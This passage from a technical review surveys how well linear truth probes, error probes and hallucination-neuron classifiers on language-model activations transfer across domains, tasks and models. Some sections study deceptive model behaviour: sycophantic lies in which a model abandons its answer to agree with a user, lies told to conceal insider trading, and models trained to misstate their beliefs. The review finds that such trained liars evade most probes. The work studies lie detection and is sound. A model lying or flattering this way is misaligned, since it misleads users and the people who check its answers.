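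Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a different explanation. They found two directions: $\mathbf t_G$, along which true statements differ from false ones whatever the wording, and $\mathbf t_P$, along which the difference reverses when the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified form, the average difference between true and false statements is

$$\mathbf d_{\text{affirmative}}=\mathbf t_G+\mathbf t_P,\qquad \mathbf d_{\text{negated}}=\mathbf t_G-\mathbf t_P$$

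A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will point roughly along $\mathbf d_{\text{affirmative}}$. On negated sentences, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones is then

$$\mathbf d_{\text{affirmative}}^{\top}\mathbf d_{\text{negated}}=\lVert\mathbf t_G\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf t_P\rVert^2$$

If $\mathbf t_P$ is longer than $\mathbf t_G$, the ranking reverses, although $\mathbf t_G$ alone would rank both kinds of sentence correctly. Bürger and colleagues' classifier separates the two directions by training on both kinds of sentence. *Truth is Universal* reports that it reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% on those lies for ordinary logistic regression.

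Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, $\mathbf t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $\mathbf t_G$ about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, meaning they almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $\mathbf t_G$ became dominant, and probes trained on the same kind of sentence transferred well to negated ones. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing.

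Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 probes failed on negated statements even though they used the last layer of LLaMA 30B and two others within eight layers of it, so choosing a later layer would not have fixed them. Their model was older and their statements were more varied than sentences about cities, and either difference could explain the failure.

### Training on many datasets at once

If a probe learns features peculiar to its training data, more varied data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this by training probes on 41 datasets and evaluating them on eight others. Those eight covered three kinds of task missing from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing stories or sentences. The wrong answers were mostly wrong options from multiple-choice tests or convincing falsehoods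 written by GPT-4, so the probes were classifying text from other sources rather than the model's own mistakes.

A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7b-chat was trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on new TruthfulQA questions and 54% on the eight test sets, where chance is 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test sets to 69%, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the improvement came more from the variety of datasets than from the number of examples.

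This only partly supports a universal hyperplane, though Liu and colleagues read it as support. The logistic regression probe reached 79% accuracy when its training data also included the test datasets. A simpler probe, whose direction is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, reached 70% without the test datasets and 72% with them, so it lost little in transfer but was never very accurate. The tasks seem to share a signal, but one too weak for a reliable detector.

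### Nearly orthogonal directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B's own answers to seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar sets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but mostly failed to transfer between the others.

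To compare two probes, Azizian and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between their directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf w_A,\mathbf w_B)=\frac{\mathbf w_A^{\top}\mathbf w_B}{\lVert\mathbf w_A\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf w_B\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. It was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When the researchers restricted the probes to a few of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of their selected dimensions.

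Some pairs of probes that count as nearly orthogonal may still share a good deal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The transfer tests are stronger evidence than these cosines. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did substantially worse. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks did not help.

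This is a problem for anyone who needs a threshold. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tried to let through at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. With the default threshold, the probes let through 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the familiar tasks, reduced the average to 25%, but the rate was still at least 47% in the worst fifth. A more cautious version designed for several tasks let through only 9% of the wrong answers, but it also accepted just 24% of the right ones.

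### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work in nearly every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these.

Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of true and false statement:

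| Kind of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | Telling the jury the correct information is "not wrong" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements in each, and the researchers removed poor examples by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 short items from an existing benchmark. Some of the false statements add "not", and others change a number or replace a name. This variety makes it harder for a probe to succeed by spotting negations.

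Another set contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. If the model had first answered A and now agreed with the user's D, that counted as a lie. The matching honest case used the same question and biography, but the user preferred A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when its first answer was wrong or its confidence was low.

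The last set covers cases in which the user expects falsehood. It consists of statements from Azaria and Mitchell placed after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this set as the lie, because it violates the user's expectation. An operator who wants to find factual errors would want the opposite labels.

The probes are logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the statement or reply.

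| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, even though fiction, ethics and logic seem to have little in common. The probes also transferred to some existing tests in which the model lies in pursuit of a goal, such as concealing insider trading. But they did barely better than chance on both new kinds of lie.

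The score of 0.28 reflects a reversed ranking, probably in large part because of the labels. A probe that learned to recognise plain factual truth from the expectation-inverted set would learn it with the sign flipped, and would score near 0 on ordinary statements. This probe seems to have learned partly that and partly something specific to the role-play. Probes trained on ordinary statements showed no such reversal on the role-play set. They scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither factual truth nor the user's expectation there.

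When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. A single hyperplane could therefore separate honest from dishonest examples in every set, including both kinds of lie that the separate probes had failed on.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to how well one would do in the other's domain. Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes account of how much the test data vary in each direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations,

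$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf w_A,\mathbf w_B)=\frac{\mathbf w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_B}}$$

A small example shows the difference. Suppose activations have two dimensions, uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they nearly contradict each other. The Mahalanobis version is

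$$\frac{100-9\times0.01}{100+9\times0.01}=0.998$$

The probes differ only in the second dimension, in which the data hardly vary, so they rank the statements almost identically. Real activations also have dimensions in which the data hardly vary. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 matter for their data.

Across all pairs of training and test domains, the Mahalanobis similarity predicted the AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis similarity and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

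The Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Probe B, trained in the test domain, separates true from false statements almost perfectly there, so probe A also ranks them well if its scores correlate strongly with B's. If the scores are uncorrelated, A ranks at chance, and if they are negatively correlated, A's ranking is reversed. This makes an $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising.

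The similarity also can't replace a test on the new domain, because computing it requires probe B, and training B requires labelled examples from that domain, which could be used to measure A's AUROC directly. It is more useful for explaining results. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and transfer, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the choice of measure. Their criticism weakens the geometric case for separate truths, but it doesn't apply to the failures that Azizian and colleagues saw when they moved probes between tasks.

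### What failed transfer can and can't prove

Transfer can fail even when a shared direction exists, as it does with negation. The probe trained on affirmative sentences mixes $\mathbf t_G$ with $\mathbf t_P$, and on negated sentences $\mathbf t_P$ cancels or outweighs the contribution of $\mathbf t_G$. Both directions separate true from false in the training data, so nothing in that data favors $\mathbf t_G$. A failed transfer therefore shows that this probe didn't isolate a general direction, but one may still exist.

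But a probe's success after joint training does not by itself show that the model represents truth the same way across domains. Suppose true and false statements differ only along $\mathbf a$ in one domain and only along $\mathbf b$ in another, with $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ orthogonal. A probe along $\mathbf a+\mathbf b$ separates both domains perfectly, although the model represents nothing common to them. A space of 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for such combinations. Azizian and colleagues saw something close to this when they added up the weights of their seven specialised probes. The resulting probe did about as well as one trained on all seven tasks, and both were only slightly worse than the specialised probes.

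A better test is to try the joint probe on a domain that was not in its training data, where a mere sum of separate directions should perform at chance. Liu and colleagues' probes were about 70% accurate on new kinds of task, which suggests some shared structure, while Azizian and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy. The joint probe in Ying and colleagues' study scored highly on domains that were all in its training data. This shows that one hyperplane can cover known domains, but it is little evidence that the probe would work on a new one.

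Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by erasing information from the activations. Once a probe has found a direction $\mathbf v$ of length 1, the researchers remove it:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-(\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf v$$

They then train a new probe on what is left, which forces it to use a direction orthogonal to $\mathbf v$, and repeat. They began by training probes on all domains together. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these and other directions shared by groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these new probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

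A second experiment used a stronger erasure method, LEACE, to remove everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance. New probes for the other kinds were still almost perfect in their own domains, but now transferred well to some domains and failed in others. This is strong evidence against the simplest one-direction view, because if empirical and fictional truth depended on a single shared direction, erasing one would have erased the other. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, most of the structure lay in directions shared by three to six domains, and little was common to all domains or unique to one.

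Some of the specific directions may reflect wording rather than truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, so the false ones in one set could share wording habits that a probe can use. Erasure doesn't show whether a direction reflects such habits or a narrow form of truth.

Ying and colleagues added truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, about 5% and 7% in the odds. They fit the idea that a general direction is a mixture that a probe can read but the model uses little.

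### Base models and chat models

Post-training appears to move sycophantic lying away from the other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophancy, in both base and chat versions of several models:

| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
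| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights much more strongly, so the size of the effect depends on how the probe is trained. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector. An operator who wants to catch sycophantic answers will need examples of sycophancy in the probe's training data. Each version of a model had its own probes, so the experiment did not test how well a base model's truth probe works on the tuned version.

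Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes that sycophancy is so separate. Pandey compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Typically, about two thirds of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's false belief were also among the most responsive to a false statement on its own. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, and 0.61 in the smallest.

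Differences in the test material seem a more likely cause of the conflict than the type of probe, which is Pandey's explanation. Pandey argues that ordinary probes overfit to details of one task, whereas a direction computed from average differences keeps only what the tasks share. But the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 were themselves ordinary logistic regressions on the full activations. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, regardless of how the model replied, and took the activations from the end of the prompt. Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had given way to the user, and took the activations from its reply. Activations at the end of the prompt could reflect the user's mistake even if those in the reply looked nothing like the activations for an ordinary false statement.

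Pandey also used direct preference optimisation to make two models less sycophantic. Mistral-7B's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% and Gemma-2-2B's from 52% to 28%, but probe transfer from sycophancy to false statements changed by less than 0.03 AUROC in either model. Ying and colleagues had suggested that the shift in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey's experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot without a comparable shift in geometry, at least in small models after a short round of training.

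### Harder statements, longer conversations and trained lies

Truth probes can also fail when the subject stays the same but the statements become harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements about which country a city is in, and harder ones that count cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated sentences and to pairs of facts, but not to counts over five cities. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city counts. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

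Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts also changed the truth direction, making it almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. The question improved some transfer as well. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic reached 0.96 on simple facts with it, but transferred only weakly without it. Asking the model to check a statement may therefore give better results, but an operator who does this should train and use the probe with the same prompt.

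*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes trained on single statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved transfer significantly.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the largest comparison of lie detectors, covers 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Its four detectors were two kinds of probe, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a separate language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The study also tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed.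 The probes and the token-probability classifier did much worse on these models, while the detector that read written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the study's design, which used written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Good results on prompted lies, even in the largest models, are therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect falsehoods a model was trained to tell.

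## Error probes across question sets and tasks

An error probe takes the model's activations for a question or an answer and predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. It is trained on graded answers from that model, so it learns from the mistakes an operator wants to catch. On new questions from the same source as the training questions, error probes often match or beat signals that need no training. Most lose that advantage on questions from other sources.

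### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early transfer test on Anthropic's models. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The target for each TriviaQA question was the fraction of the model's 30 sampled answers that were right. An extra output layer produced the estimate, but training changed the whole model, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, which would leave the model unchanged.

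The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and Python programming. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
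| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The trivia-trained model's estimates ranked arithmetic questions well but were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, the model gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, though the estimates there went from too low to too high. Larger models also ranked questions from new tasks better.

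Error probes need labelled answers for training and token probabilities don't, so a useful probe should do more than beat chance on a new task. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tests probes on datasets they weren't trained on, both within one kind of task and across kinds. Stacey and colleagues summarise its finding as weak transfer, with probes rarely beating untrained signals outside their training data.

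*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains the probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high, instead of whether the answer is right. For each training question, the researchers store the model's activations from one ordinary answer and compute the entropy from ten randomly sampled answers. They then split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, at the threshold that keeps the values within each group closest together, and fit a logistic regression to tell the groups apart. This method doesn't require graded answers for training or repeated sampling once the probe is trained.

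Semantic entropy probes and ordinary error probes were about equally good on question sets used in training, with average differences between −2.0 and 2.8 AUROC points across six combinations of model and answer length. On question sets not used in training, the semantic entropy probes were better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers.

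Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that whether a model would vary its answer may be easier to detect in its activations than whether the answer is correct, because correctness depends on the outside world. The second is that ordinary error probes may learn something specific to the dataset, such as a topic the model handles badly that hardly occurs elsewhere. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. A semantic entropy probe also has the same weakness as semantic entropy itself. If the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times, the probe learns to treat that question as safe.

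### Five distances from the training data

Studies of error probes have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they ran different tests. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the studies they surveyed used the same combination of out-of-domain datasets, and that 46% left out a strong untrained signal for comparison. Their own framework, ProbeDrift, tests every method in the same five settings, always with 1,800 training examples. They trained over 2,000 probes in all. When the test set is SciQ, a collection of science questions, the settings are:

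| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-domain | 1,800 examples from SciQ |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, including summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries |

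Three of the six test sets have short answers, averaging about two words. The other three have long answers or summaries, averaging 37 words. An answer's quality is its AlignScore, a smaller language model's estimate of how well the answer agrees with a reference text.

The next table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network from Azaria and Mitchell, applied to middle-layer activations averaged over the answer. The hybrid, HUQ-SATMD, combines sequence probability with a measure of how far the activations are from those of the training examples.

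| Setting | Probe, short answers | Hybrid, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Probe, long answers | Sequence probability, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
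| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Sequence probability involves no training, so its score is the same in every row. On short answers, the probe beats it only in-domain, and with Gemma-2-9B, Google's open-weight model, the probe loses there too, scoring 0.58 against 0.64. Of the eleven trained and hybrid methods in the study, only HUQ-SATMD beat sequence probability on short answers outside its own domain, and only in the leave-one-out setting with Llama, by 0.02. It ranked answers worse than chance when trained on medical questions, so researchers who ran only the leave-one-out test would have recommended a method that can fail badly.

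The sequence probability here is the product of the token probabilities, without length normalisation. Normalisation makes a large difference on SciQ, where the plain product had a PRR of 0.58 and the normalised version 0.20. Semantic entropy averaged 0.51 on the short-answer sets with Llama.

The probe did worst after training on medical questions, although answering medical questions is more like answering science questions than summarising is. Similarity between tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the differences among the five settings. Stacey and colleagues point out that a change of dataset can alter answer length, variety, subject and difficulty at once. The probe loses accuracy in each setting, but the experiment doesn't show which of these changes causes the loss.

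The main results also come from a single training run per probe. Over five training runs on only three datasets, the probe averaged 0.58 in-domain, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.22 after training on several summarisation datasets. The original run gave 0.59, 0.36 and 0.30, so the usual drop from in-domain performance is a little larger than the single run suggested. Scores far below zero are less dependable. A last-layer probe trained on summaries scored −0.33 on SciQ in one run but averaged −0.02 over five.

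### Long answers and the choice of grader

No method did well on long answers outside its own domain. The untrained signals weren't a good alternative, because the best of the nine averaged only 0.10 with Llama.

Part of the problem is that the grader, AlignScore, matches human judgement less closely on summaries than on question answering. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand and recorded a preference for 50 pairs in each of three datasets. Somers' D here is the share of pairs on which AlignScore agrees with the researcher minus the share on which it disagrees. It was 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA, but 0.32 on XSum, a set of news summaries, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56. A probe trained to predict AlignScore on such summaries is therefore learning labels that only loosely match human judgement.

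Changing the grader changed the results considerably. When GPT-5 graded the same probe's long answers, PRR was 0.33 in-domain and between 0.08 and 0.14 elsewhere. For PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the researchers also trained the probe on GPT-5's grades. It then scored 0.69 in-domain, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on summaries. The loss is still large, but some of the signal clearly transferred in this case. Measured against AlignScore, the same probe scored −0.08 even in-domain, so the two graders must disagree widely about which PubmedQA answers are good. The near-zero results for long answers therefore hold for AlignScore labels and may not hold for better ones.

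### Choices that look harmless in-domain

Anyone building a probe has to choose which layer and tokens to use. The table gives average PRR over six open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA.

| Probe input | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
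| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

In-domain, using the last layer lowers the probe's score by 0.04, and using only the last token lowers it by 0.02. A developer who tested only on familiar data might reasonably ignore both differences. When the probe is trained on a different task, the same two choices remove more than half of the signal that remains. The last layer may transfer poorly because, as Kossen and colleagues suggest, it mainly prepares the next token, which varies greatly between tasks. Averaging over the answer's tokens could help by cancelling details specific to single tokens.

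The training label, by contrast, can have a large effect in-domain too. On short answers graded by GPT-5, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades scored 0.86 in-domain and 0.72 in the leave-one-out setting, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for a probe trained on AlignScore. When the answers were graded by AlignScore instead, the two probes scored about the same in-domain, and the GPT-5-trained probe scored slightly higher in the leave-one-out setting (0.56 against 0.52).

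The probe's design mattered less. Larger and smaller networks and a linear probe fitted by gradient descent all lost similar amounts of accuracy. Linear probes fitted with an exact formula did worse. Quadrupling the training data raised the leave-one-out score for Llama only from 0.36 to 0.40.

### Backing off to sequence probability

Since the probe is better on familiar inputs and sequence probability is better on unfamiliar ones, Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how unfamiliar an input is by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average training activations in units that reflect how much the training data vary in each direction. If the new distance has rank $r$ when added to the distances of $N$ training examples, then $R=r/(N+1)$ runs from near 0 for the most familiar inputs to near 1 for the least. The weight of sequence probability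 is

$$w=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

and the combined uncertainty is

$$u=w\,u_{\text{sequence}}+(1-w)\,u_{\text{probe}}$$

Both uncertainties are ranks within the test set, scaled to a common range. This makes two very different scores comparable, but the method can score an answer only as part of a batch.

With 1,800 training examples, an input whose distance ranks 360th has an $R$ of 0.2, so sequence probability gets 70% of the weight and the probe 30%. Inputs farther away than the median training example rely on sequence probability alone. If the new inputs resemble the training data exactly, half of them are past the median, and the probe's average weight is only one eighth. Even that small weight apparently helps in-domain, where the combination scored 0.66 on short answers with Llama, better than either part. In the leave-one-out setting it scored 0.61. In the three other settings it scored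 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so backing off prevents the probe from doing harm there but adds nothing. With Gemma, the leave-one-out score was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 of sequence probability.

The method fails on long answers because it falls back on a signal that performs at chance. It lowered the in-domain score from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 with Llama and to 0.03 with Gemma. In the other settings, its score never exceeded 0.03. The distance can show that a question is unlike the probe's training data, but not whether the fallback works on such questions. An operator would have to check that with some graded answers.

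### Larger reasoning models

Newer and larger models showed much the same loss. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used three open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They fitted each probe on 256 graded responses from one benchmark, chose its settings on another 256, and then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks. The four benchmarks cover trivia, olympiad mathematics and two broad sets of academic questions. The table gives average AUROC.

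| Signal | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, in-domain | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Number of tokens written | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The mass-mean probe, a simple type based on average activations, lost only 1.4 to 4.1 points in transfer, but it started from a lower level than the linear probe, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests. It did little better than counting tokens, which works because these models tend to write more when they get an answer wrong. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the transferred mass-mean probe's score fell to between 0.62 and 0.67.

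The averages hide large differences between pairs of benchmarks. For Magistral Small, a linear probe fitted on MMLU-Pro, one of the two academic sets, had an AUROC of 0.83 on olympiad mathematics, as good as a probe fitted on the mathematics itself. A linear probe fitted on TriviaQA scored 0.42 on the same mathematics set. With Gemma 4, two small neural networks fitted on TriviaQA both reached 0.80 on that benchmark but scored exactly 0.50 on the other three, which suggests that they gave every response the same score. An operator would notice that failure without any labels, since the detector would flag everything or nothing, but the failure of the linear probe that scored 0.42 would be much harder to spot.

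These probe results come from one random seed, and Braun and colleagues were arguing for a competing signal that needs no labels. Their signal scored 0.73, 0.74 and 0.66 on the three models and clearly beat the transferred mass-mean probe only on Qwen3.5.

### Hallucination neurons in six fields

If errors in every field involved the same few neurons, a detector using only those neurons might transfer better than one using whole layers. Earlier research identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicts wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for such neurons in six fields, using five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

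They scored each neuron by its activation $a_j$ times the length of the weight vector $\mathbf w_j$ through which it affects the rest of the model:

$$c_j=a_j\,\lVert\mathbf w_j\rVert$$

A logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights then predicted errors from these scores. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights are the hallucination neurons for that field. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a field and 0.56 across fields. The gap appeared in all five models.

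| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

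Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each field has its own population of hallucination neurons. Their experiment can't establish this, because the tasks differed along with the fields. The general questions were trivia, the financial task was to classify the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task was to decide whether a program had a security flaw. They suggest that law and science transfer to each other because both require structured reasoning. But both datasets are also multiple-choice tests, and the shared format could explain the result just as well. Separating these explanations would require testing legal and scientific questions in several formats.

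Some classifiers did worse than chance when transferred to another field. In the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one field are linked to right answers in the other. But that classifier's AUROC on code was only 0.56, so it had hardly learned to detect errors even there. Some test cells were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

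The selection of neurons was unstable even within a field. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same field with another random seed, on average 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Finding different neurons in two fields is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The selected neurons can indicate errors within a field, but this result provides no evidence that they cause those errors.

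### Combining scores instead of activations

The best results for a trained detector come from classifiers trained on the outputs of other uncertainty signals instead of on activations. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) combined 17 signals for short answers, including token probabilities, several measures of agreement among ten samples, stated confidence and P(True). In the simplest version, a logistic regression learns one weight for each signal. The paper tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose activations outsiders can't access.

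The researchers trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on a related one: from one set of mathematics problems to another, between two sets of factual questions, between two kinds of programming problem, and between long answers about rivers and about edible mushrooms. The transferred ensemble beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 settings, tied with it in 2 and did worse in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of an ensemble trained on the test domain's own data, and in 13 settings it was no lower. When trained and tested on the same domain, simple ensembles often needed only 100 to 200 labelled responses to reach their full accuracy.

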